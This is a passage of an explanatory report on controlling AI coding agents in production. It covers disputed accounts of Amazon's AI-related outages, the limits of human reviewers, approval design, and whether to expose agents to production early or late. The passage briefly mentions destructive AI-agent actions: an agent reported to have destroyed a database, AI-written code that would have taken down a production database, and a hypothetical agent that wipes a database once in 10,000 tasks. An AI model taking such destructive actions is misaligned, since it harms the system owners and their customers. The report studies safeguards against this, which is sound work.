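A second dispute followed in March, after a series of outages at Amazon's online shop, one of which lasted almost six hours. In *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the Financial Times quoted a briefing note by the executive Dave Treadwell that required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day programme that adds "controlled friction"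 to changes in about 335 important systems. That programme is consistent with Amazon's denial if it applies to all changes, AI-assisted or not, but the sign-off rule in the briefing note contradicts the denial.

Accounts also differ on how much AI contributed. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays reports that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that someone removed that reference before the meeting. Amazon maintains that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The tool didn't need write access to contribute to an outage, because the engineer who followed its advice had that access.

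### What a reviewer can catch

Most of these controls end with a person who must approve the change. With the web shop's figures, about 4.5% of the changes that pass the sandbox are harmful. A reviewer who catches half of those lowers that share to about 2.3%. But the reviewer will usually see many good changes in a row, and each one makes it more tempting to skim the next.

An anonymous Amazon engineer says in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether", though one engineer's account can't show how common this is. In the same article, David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code reviews, describes AI-written code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review but would have taken down the company's production database.

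Careful reviewers catch problems that tests miss. Nolan also cites a METR study in which human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that passed a prominent coding test.

Even a careful reviewer needs to see more than the code to judge a change. The shop's one-line migration looks correct, but the customer table contains duplicate addresses, so the reviewer needs to see a count of them next to the code. In Podala Narasimha's design, the approver sees who requested the action, why, the exact arguments and a simulated result. The approval expires and applies only to that exact call.

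As with permission prompts in a sandbox, asking for approval less often also makes a dangerous request, such as one to delete a disk, easier to notice.

### How early to let an agent into production

Some evidence is available only in production, which is a reason to expose an agent to it early. On its first day of real input, the fabrication monitor made a mistake that its offline tests had not predicted. Microsoft's severe incidents often came from infrastructure, deployment or other services, which a sandbox reproduces badly. Starting early also lets a team find such problems while the agent still has few permissions and little depends on it.

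However, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) argues that failures found in staging are orders of magnitude cheaper to fix. Failures in production can also harm customers, who usually haven't agreed to take part in a test. Limited exposure is also unlikely to reveal rare disasters. An agent that wipes a database once in 10,000 tasks will almost certainly get through a month of careful trials, and the owner may then give it more access because of its clean record.

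The best route probably depends on whether somebody can undo the agent's actions. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* suggests that a canary on live traffic may be enough for an agent that only summarises, while one that changes records may need shadow runs or approvals. The shop's owner could let an agent query a replica in the first week and release changes to product descriptions soon afterwards, because a wrong description is easy to correct. Refunds and emails to customers should wait much longer. The agent never needs the ability to delete the backups, however good its record is.
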